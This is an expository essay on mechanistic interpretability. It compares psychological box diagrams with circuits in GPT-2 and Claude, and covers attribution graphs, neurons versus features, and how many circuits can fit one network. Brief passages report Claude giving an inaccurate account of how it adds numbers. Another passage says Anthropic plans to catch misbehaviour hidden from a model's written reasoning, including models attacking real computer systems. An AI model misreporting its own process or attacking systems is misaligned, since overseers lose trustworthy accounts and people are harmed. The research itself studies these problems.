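Here P means probability. A simulation by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow provides an estimate of the bottom figure. They trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged versions, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections. By their strictest criterion, 126 versions lost irregular past tenses but kept regular ones, and one did the reverse. The chance that two versions picked at random would form a double dissociation is therefore about 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or 1.3 in a million.

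If the figure for a two-route network were 13 in a million, finding such a pair would multiply the odds of two routes over one by ten. Davies suggests measuring this figure by damaging a comparable two-route network, but does not report a result. Patients in published studies are also not a random pair, because neuropsychologists report the most striking cases they find, and the more patients they examine, the more likely they are to find a rare one. Plunkett and Bandelow found their pair by examining thousands of networks.

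The location of the damage may help researchers choose between diagrams. Hans-Lukas Teuber's original 1955 definition of double dissociation required the two patients to have injuries in different places, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition. Coltheart argues that a purely psychological theory makes no predictions about places in the brain, so facts about them cannot confirm or refute it. Davies answers that such a theory makes no predictions about brain-damaged patients either, unless researchers add assumptions about how damage affects the mind. With suitable assumptions, the location of an injury can also be evidence. Injuries in different places would make random damage to one uniform network a less likely explanation, but would not exclude a network like Plaut and Shallice's, where the opposite patterns also came from damage in different places.

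### Testing the methods on a computer chip

Nobody knows the correct diagram of a human brain, so it is hard to judge how reliably such methods find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip whose block diagram engineers know. The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the arithmetic unit or the small stores called registers. It then saves the result and fetches the next instruction.

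Other researchers had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours, then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

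If one transistor in a chip is necessary only for *Donkey Kong* and another only for *Space Invaders*, they form a perfect double dissociation, even though the chip has no part built for either game. Its transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, which the games use in different ways.

Jonas and Kording also measured the transistors' activity. Averaged over small areas of the chip, it had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Other methods had mixed results:

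| Method | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | A group that stores information, and a group that controls several registers | It suggested several types of transistor, but the chip has only one |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A close relation for a few transistors | The transistors shown as examples do not directly control brightness |
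| Test whether activity in one area helps predict later activity in another | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic | In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | The chip's clock signals, and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip carries out an instruction |

The methods found real structure in the chip but did not recover its block diagram. Jonas and Kording argue that we have little reason to trust these methods on a brain if they fail on a simple chip. The chip should have been easier, because its transistors behave predictably and the experimenters could record and disable every one.

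Jonas and Kording also acknowledge important differences between brains and microprocessors. Nerve cells are slower than transistors but have far more inputs, and many more of them work at once. Brains also have more redundancy and more specialised areas. Losing a single cell rarely matters in a large brain, and neuropsychologists usually study damage to whole regions. Jonas and Kording concede that removing a larger part, such as the console's separate graphics chip, might show roughly what that part does, but they would not count this as understanding how it works.

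The choice of behaviours seems a more serious problem. *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* differ mostly in the program on the game cartridge, which the processor reads from memory, so no experiment on the processor alone could find a box for either game. Jonas and Kording recognise that the games were too complicated for isolating one operation, and that removing transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single calculation. They reply that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since even a simple task involves many processes in the brain.

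The experiment mainly shows how hard it is to discover a diagram from scratch. Sternberg and Townsend had an easier problem, because they started with two rival diagrams and looked for measurements on which the diagrams differed. Jonas and Kording agree that a correct guess about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test. For example, someone who suspected that certain transistors handled carrying in addition could disable them and check whether only the sums that need a carry came out wrong. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by disabling some of its parts.

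## Circuit diagrams of trained networks and the parts they leave unopened

Jonas and Kording could check their results against the engineers' diagram of the chip. Nobody has such a diagram of a trained language model, because no engineer planned the steps it follows. In other ways a model is much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can disable any part and run the same sentence through it a thousand times. In Harvard University's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, the vision researcher Thomas Fel calls such a model "a glass box", because all its numbers are visible but nobody yet knows what they mean. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic, interviewed in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, compares studying a model to finding out how a mouse works. Researchers turn off a part and see whether the behaviour stops.

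Researchers who study trained networks usually present the result as a box-and-arrow diagram, called a circuit. A psychologist who draws a box has to guess whether anything in the brain corresponds to it. Network researchers instead have too many parts that could be drawn as boxes, from single weights to whole layers, and nothing in the network indicates which ones should be.

### Who gets the drink

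The best-known early circuit explains how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the model finds the names mentioned so far, drops any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains.

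GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. At every position in a text, a head gives each earlier position a weight, which determines how much information it takes from there. Researchers call these weights its attention pattern, and say that a head attends to the positions with large weights. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but replaced what one head sent along one route with what it sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model then favoured "Mary" less, the head mattered on that route. Three heads in the late layers had the largest helpful effect on the output, so the next step was to find the heads that influenced where those three attend, and so on back towards the input. The main line of the circuit looks like this:

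```
[ detect that "John" occurs twice ]     duplicate token heads, induction heads
                |
                v
[ turn attention away from "John" ]     S-inhibition heads
                |
                v
[ copy the name attended to ]           name mover heads
                |
                v
             "Mary"
```

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The other three classes are previous token heads, which give the induction heads information about the preceding word; two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely; and eight backup name movers, which take over the copying if the regular name movers stop.

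Wang and colleagues invented several of these names, and some have better support than others. To test the label "name mover", they calculated what each of the three heads would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

"S-inhibition" (S stands for "subject") is easier to misread. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes these heads as suppressing the wrong answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account by the language model GPT-5 that says the heads lower the wrong name's score in the output. In the original experiments, however, the heads acted on the name movers' attention, and they mostly passed on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. When Wang and colleagues altered only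 the positional information coming from earlier heads, the model's preference for "Mary" fell nearly as much as when they interfered with the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the names made little difference.

The label "negative name mover" also turned out to be too narrow. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model's predictions from being too confident. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the two heads on ordinary text and found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. The label fits the kind of sentence Wang and colleagues studied, but the head does the same to words that are not names.

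### Can 26 heads do the job alone?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task without the other heads by replacing those heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The averages contain no information about which name occurs twice, but they do preserve the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why the model predicts "Mary" over "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

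Wang and colleagues measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 for the whole model, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and 3.10 for the circuit, or about 22 to 1. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the original difference, which they count as evidence of faithfulness.

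If a model has two routes to the same answer, a diagram of either one will score well on faithfulness even though it omits the other. Wang and colleagues found such a case when they disabled all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. McDougall and colleagues later attributed part of this recovery to copy suppression, since the suppressing head has less copying to oppose once the name movers are gone. The neuropsychologists' assumption that damage never adds boxes or arrows is therefore false for GPT-2 small.

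To look for other omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. These stayed close when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the combinations that produced the largest gap, they found some that left the two as much as 3.09 apart, almost the size of the preference they were trying to explain. They admit that the circuit fails this test. A simpler circuit, without the backup or negative heads, came closer to the whole model's score than the full circuit did, within 0.1, but its incompleteness was easier to show.

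The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting which name occurs twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for the usual sentences. When they repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Craver expects an explanation to answer what-if questions of this kind, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit.

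Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researchers' choices. The score can change considerably with seemingly minor decisions, such as whether experimenters replace a head's output with an average or with its output for another sentence, and whether they cut whole heads or single connections. Averaging over sentences can also hide errors. If a circuit's logit difference were 2 too high on half the sentences and 2 too low on the rest, its average would match the model's perfectly. The 87 per cent figure applies to this circuit under one way of blanking the rest of the model, and it doesn't mean that the diagram contains 87 per cent of the explanation.

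### How an attribution graph is made

Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and did not take apart the rest of the network. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small is followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of ordinary units called neurons. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for drawing diagrams of what the MLPs do. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Both papers appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research that tries to turn language models into programs people can understand.

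The diagrams, called attribution graphs, use features as boxes instead of neurons. To find these features, researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to produce the same output as the MLPs from the same input. The transcoder has a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement model's first choice of next word matched the original's about half the time.

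Researchers then adapt the replacement model to a single prompt. They record the original model's attention patterns and use them unchanged. At each layer and position, they also measure the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output, and add it to the transcoder's output. The adapted model gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

Each active feature becomes a box. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the influence of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activity multiplied by a constant, and all the influences on a feature add up. If a feature receives a total input of 10, with 6 from one earlier feature, 1 from another and 3 from the corrections, the graph shows arrows with those strengths. Most diagrams in psychology, including Atkinson and Shiffrin's, have no quantities attached to their arrows.

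A complete graph is too large to read, so a program discards the boxes and arrows that contribute least to the output. People then look at the texts in which each remaining feature is active, name the feature, and group features that seem to play the same role. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues grouped several features as "Texas". Arrows ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" towards the answer, "Austin".

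The names and groups of features depend on judgement, and automatic scores for feature labels have the weaknesses described earlier. A better test is to intervene in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model identifies the state as a step towards naming the capital. The result is evidence for the group as a whole, and would have been much the same if one or two features in it had the wrong name.

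### Error nodes and borrowed attention

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node stands for the MLP activity at that point that the features don't capture. It has arrows going out, because this activity affects later features, but none coming in. This makes it a black box, and anyone tracing an answer backwards has to stop there.

Error nodes show what is unexplained more clearly than filler terms do. Nobody could mistake "error" for an explanation, and readers can see how much of a feature's input is unexplained. In the example with a total of 10, it is three tenths. Broadbent and Baddeley had no way to calculate such a proportion for the filter or the central executive. But the adapted model matches the original perfectly on its prompt because the researchers add the difference between them back in, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

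The borrowed attention patterns leave a less visible gap. An attribution graph can show that a head carried information about "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary", which is the main thing to explain in the sentence about the drink. Noticing the repeated name and turning attention away from it both work by changing an attention pattern, so an attribution graph would omit most of what Wang and colleagues discovered. Their circuit, in turn, explains little about the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that freezing attention can make a graph miss the interesting part of a computation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain a head's attention in terms of pairs of features, one at the position the head serves and one at the position it attends to.

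Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only part of what the model does. So a clear graph is some evidence about how Claude handled one prompt, but the published cases are a poor guide to how simple the model's methods usually are.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

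The sum 36 + 59 is one of the clear cases. To label the features involved, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature that responds to a particular first number appears as a line parallel to one side, and one that responds to a particular total appears as a diagonal. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 appears as dots spaced ten apart. These plots support labels much more firmly than a few stories about liars support the label "deception" for a feature that is active in them.

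The graph has two routes that meet at the end:

```
36, 59 --> [ add rough sizes ] ----> [ total near 92 ] -----+

+--> [ 95 ]
6, 9 ----> [ look up 6 + 9 ] ------> [ total ends in 5 ] ---+
```

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer even though the estimate is three too low. The two-route method in the first section is similar, but it rounds in a way that guarantees the right answer, while Claude's features give only a vague idea of the total. If the estimate slipped to 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer could be wrong. The diagram therefore implies that a fault in the rough route should tend to make answers wrong by ten, and a fault in the other route should make the last digit wrong. Lindsey and colleagues tested the second kind of fault by swapping in features for a different pair of final digits, and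 the last digit of the answer changed to match.

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also helps in texts that contain no sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal first published in 1960. To predict the year of publication, the model has to add 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. The same box is active in both cases, although a person might describe one as arithmetic and the other as knowing about journals.

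When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it replies that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This describes column addition, but the graph shows no carry. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of doing them during training. Claude's reply is a how-possibly model of its own behaviour. Similarly, the rehearsal that Sternberg's students reported was apparently not how they searched the list.

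The graph covers only the case where Claude gives the answer immediately. If the model wrote out column addition line by line, each written digit would become part of its input for the next step, and the carry might then affect later digits. The mismatch shows that Claude's explanation is unreliable in this case, but the model may still carry in others.

### Neurons or features

The graph for 36 + 59 consists of the transcoder's features, which are not parts of Claude. Ameisen and colleagues accepted this because most researchers had given up on single neurons. Anthropic (2023) had argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Astral Codex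 Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". There are 130,816 such pairs among 512 neurons, but neuron 1 alone would not show whether the text was about a cat or a chair.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped introduce the idea of superposition, argued that the evidence for it had been misread. According to Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron that seems to combine arbitrary concepts has mostly branched into related ones as it learned. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The most famous mixed neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A simpler explanation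 is that it detects a pointed shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function, and another 7 per cent have two related functions. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that these figures can't be compared directly, because they come from different models and the tools and standards also changed. For GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, Hindustan Times gives Cammarata's new figure as about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons.

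Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on how much weak activity one includes and how broadly one defines "one thing". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The objection has some merit, because an observer can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The description "pointed shape" avoids this problem only because it also predicts which new pictures will leave the neuron inactive.

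Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), therefore relies more on prediction. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text will seldom resemble the right kind of passage. The descriptions could also guide someone to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more impressive. Blanking the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the model's specialised sub-networks raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activity that the descriptions cover. Tigges and colleagues still find some neurons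 that really do have unrelated meanings.

Work from Anthropic itself gives a different reason to use neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it active. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a question about password-cracking software and a question about the Gospels. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

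This result is narrower than the claim that a neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could add "John" in one text and something unrelated in another without contributing both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stand for related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many readable parts, much as a double dissociation in Plaut and Shallice's network came from connections that served every word.

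Neurons are parts of the network itself, so a graph made of all its neurons needs no replacement model and has no error nodes. Researchers had expected such graphs to be much more crowded than graphs made of features, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give a description as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders do. That removes one of the main practical reasons for preferring learned features. The choice still isn't obvious, because a component can be real without being a useful box, as the four quarters of Franklin-Hall's nerve cell are. The better set of boxes is the one that lets researchers predict more of what happens when they interfere with the model, and they have not yet thoroughly compared neurons and features in this way.

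Neurons with clear meanings would also leave a lot unexplained. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that researchers may understand part of what each neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might play a quite different role when it is active together with a neuron for socks. MLP neurons also do not determine by themselves where an attention head attends, so a graph of neurons can have the same gap as a graph of features.

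### A change of aims at Anthropic

For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed at a complete mechanistic explanation of a neural network, which meant dividing it into interpretable components and working out how these interact. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, the first author of the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that the team's priorities had changed. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, and to find out why models have done things like attacking real computer systems. It also plans to describe what models do at several levels of abstraction.

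Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues in reply that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really going on.

These are decisions about where to put effort, so they don't refute the mechanists. Craver never recommended aiming for an ideally complete description. But the decisions do count against the hope that access to every weight would make such a description easy to get. To someone investigating a particular incident, a partial diagram that answers one question may be more useful than a fuller one years later. Psychologists made a similar choice when they drew boxes without waiting for neuroscience.

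### What philosophers make of circuits

Several philosophers regard circuit research as a search for mechanisms. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that researchers should combine strategies as biologists do when they study how an organism's parts are organised. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, lists three of these strategies: dividing the system into relevant parts, locating operations in them, and putting the parts back together. Testing whether 26 heads can do the task alone is an attempt to put the parts back together. Millière and Buckner (2024), in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give most weight to interventions, because information that researchers can extract from a network's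 activations may play no role in what it does.

The circuit for Mary and John fits this reading well. Its boxes are working parts of GPT-2 small, and several of its arrows passed tests in which Wang and colleagues interfered with a single route. On Craver's scale of completeness it is a sketch, with some of its gaps marked. Attribution graphs fit less well. A graph describes the mechanism of the adapted replacement model and is a hypothesis about the original, so it could be accurate about the replacement but wrong about the original. Experiments on the original model, such as the swap from Texas to California, test this hypothesis, but they have covered far fewer arrows than the graphs contain.

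Williams and colleagues, who warned about the double meaning of "feature", doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They think the right division depends partly on what someone wants to explain. That seems right about heads and features. Heads are good boxes for explaining why the model outputs "Mary" instead of "John", and features are better for explaining why it outputs "Austin". But for a given question, only some divisions predict the results of interventions, so the choice is not arbitrary.

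Some facts about a network may not depend much on what its individual parts do. Huneman (2010), in *Topological Explanations and Robustness in Biological Sciences*, argues that the overall pattern of connections can explain why a system survives damage. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, and each of these 24 layers adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Information can pass through any layer or bypass it, so there are 2²⁴ routes from input to output, or nearly 17 million. Removing one layer leaves half of these routes, and removing every MLP after the first leaves only 2¹³, or 8,192.

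Wang and colleagues found that disabling any one MLP after the first left the model able to do the task, while disabling all of them together made it fail. Counting the routes through the diagram helps explain why the model tolerates single losses, without requiring a label for any box. But the count treats all layers alike, so it doesn't explain why disabling the first MLP alone did serious harm. That would require finding out what the first MLP does, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs for later work.

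## When many diagrams fit the same network

The circuit that leads GPT-2 small to predict "Mary" passed several of Wang and colleagues' tests, but other diagrams might have passed them too. Psychologists met this problem when Townsend and others showed that a parallel search can take exactly as long as a serial one. People who study trained networks might hope to avoid it, because they have much better access to their subject than psychologists do.

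Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that hope in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria in use. If two incompatible diagrams meet the criteria equally well, meeting them is no reason to prefer either, and on that evidence each remains a how-possibly model.

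### Two diagrams for one logic gate

Exclusive or, usually written XOR, is a small enough task to check by hand. It has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Both of these diagrams always give the right answer:

```
Not both:    A, B --> [ A or B ] ---------+

+--> [ are both 1? ] ---> answer
             A, B --> [ not both ] -------+

One alone:   A, B --> [ A but not B ] ----+

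+--> [ is either 1? ] --> answer
             A, B --> [ B but not A ] ----+
```

The box "A or B" also gives 1 when both inputs are 1. The intermediate values for the four possible inputs are:

| A | B | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

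The diagrams differ only in their intermediate values. To find out which of these a network uses, researchers perform an interchange intervention, copying an internal state from one run into another. Suppose a neuron might carry either "A or B" or "A but not B". They run the network with both inputs at 1 and record the neuron's activity. Then they run it with both inputs at 0, but force the neuron to the recorded activity. If the neuron carries "A or B", the copied value is 1. Since "not both" is also 1 in the new run, the answer should change from 0 to 1. If the neuron carries "A but not B", the copied value is 0 and the answer should stay at 0.

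Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives a score for each intermediate value:

```
interchange intervention accuracy =
    pairs for which the network and the diagram give the same answer after the swap
    -----------------------------------------------------------------------------
                                    all pairs
```

XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs, counting each input paired with itself. A perfect match scores 1, but a wrong guess can still score fairly well. In a network that follows only the one-alone diagram, someone who mistook the "A but not B" neuron for "A or B" would predict 10 of the 16 answers correctly, a score of 0.625. For larger tasks, researchers cannot try every pair, so they have to use a sample.

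A diagram that matches a network under such interventions is a causal abstraction of it. This standard is close to Kaplan and Craver's rule for matching a model's variables to parts of a mechanism. It is much stricter than requiring only that the diagram give the right answers, but more than one diagram can still meet it.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own.

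They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, so that every label fitted the neuron's activity and followed from the labels of the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

Many diagrams can fit the same network partly because a neuron's activity varies by degrees, while a logic gate is either on or off. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only B is 1, 0.6 when only A is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. Someone who counts anything above 0.25 as "on" will label the neuron "A or B". With a cut-off of 0.5 the label is "A", and with 0.75 it is "A and B". The number of possible combinations of labels multiplies as a circuit gains neurons.

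Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with the two diagrams above and searching the same network for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate values. This time they required an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each diagram.

It may seem impossible for both diagrams to pass every swap in one network, but a simple construction shows how it can happen:

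```
layer 1:   [ A or B ]      [ not both ]      [ A ]

layer 2:   [ on if all three are on ]
           [ on if "A or B" and "not both" are on and "A" is off ]

answer:    [ on if either unit in layer 2 is on ]
```

The answer is 1 exactly when "A or B" and "not both" are both on, whatever values an experimenter copies into them, because the third unit only affects which unit in layer 2 comes on. So the not-both diagram passes every test. The units in layer 2 carry "A but not B" and "B but not A", and the answer is 1 whenever either is on, so the one-alone diagram also passes, as a correct description of a different layer.

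These two explanations are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, because they account for the same behaviour by different algorithms. They are still compatible in the ordinary sense, and a fuller diagram of the network would include both. Other differences may be only notational. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that fit perfectly. One requires "A or B" and "not both". Another uses the same neurons to rule out "neither" and "both", which is equivalent. The remaining two contain a redundant step. The totals therefore exaggerate how much the explanations conflict, though the 159 mappings may not all be compatible in the way the two diagrams in the construction are.

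Larger networks had more explanations. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because they leave out circuits that keep most of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping.

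Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity for each. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which might also reduce the number of explanations, but they have far more parts.

Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, because the rest was too large, and found 3,209 circuits that did those layers' part of the task perfectly. If the earlier layers contain even one that does their part, the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits.

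### Alternative circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract several and compare them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this for a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and later sees "A B C" should continue with "D". They used a program that checks connections one by one and removes each one if the model does almost as well without it. Running it on words from different frequency bands, from common to rare, they obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

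Circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the others, so although the circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, these differences don't show that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same kind of word also produced different circuits. When a model has several connections that can do the same job, small chance differences determine which ones the program keeps.

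To check whether the tests were too weak to detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that copying and recall used different parts of the networks, and the same tests then detected the difference. The copying result is therefore mostly reassuring, since the many circuits seem to be different partial diagrams of one mechanism. But it also means that a missing arrow in such a diagram is poor evidence that the model doesn't use that connection.

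The arrows also get less testing than a circuit's score suggests. When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of its components, even those the diagram leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the diagram.

Groups of neurons can have substitutes too. Goodfire's essay on neurons describes a Qwen model that answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" without a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. Using smaller models and similar riddles, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each riddle and replaced their activity with their activity on an easier question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer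 was the riddle's tempting wrong answer. This made the wrong answer more likely than the right one in 28 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each had the same effect. This happened mostly when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how the choice of intervention can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero made a model much less sure of the capital of a country, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity for a different capital had almost no effect, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. So the zeroing result alone doesn't justify labeling the group as knowledge about capitals. The model needed the neurons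 to be on, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular country.

### When the mapping can be anything

Every interchange intervention depends on a rule for finding a diagram's intermediate values in the network. The rule can be as simple as "this neuron is above 0.5". Many researchers also allow linear mappings, in which a value is read from a weighted sum of neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated.

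They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that does the task, under fairly mild assumptions. Each layer must keep enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and must have at least one pattern of activity that leads to each possible answer. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps, and it must be possible to list the inputs, as it is with texts.

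A mapping that works like a lookup table can make many diagrams fit the same network. If every input produces a different pattern in a layer, the pattern identifies the input. The mapping can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input and, after a swap, select a pattern that makes the network give the required answer. The algorithm is then in the mapping, and the network only has to turn the selected pattern into an answer. Similarly, code-breakers who may invent a new key for every letter can turn any coded message into any text of the same length.

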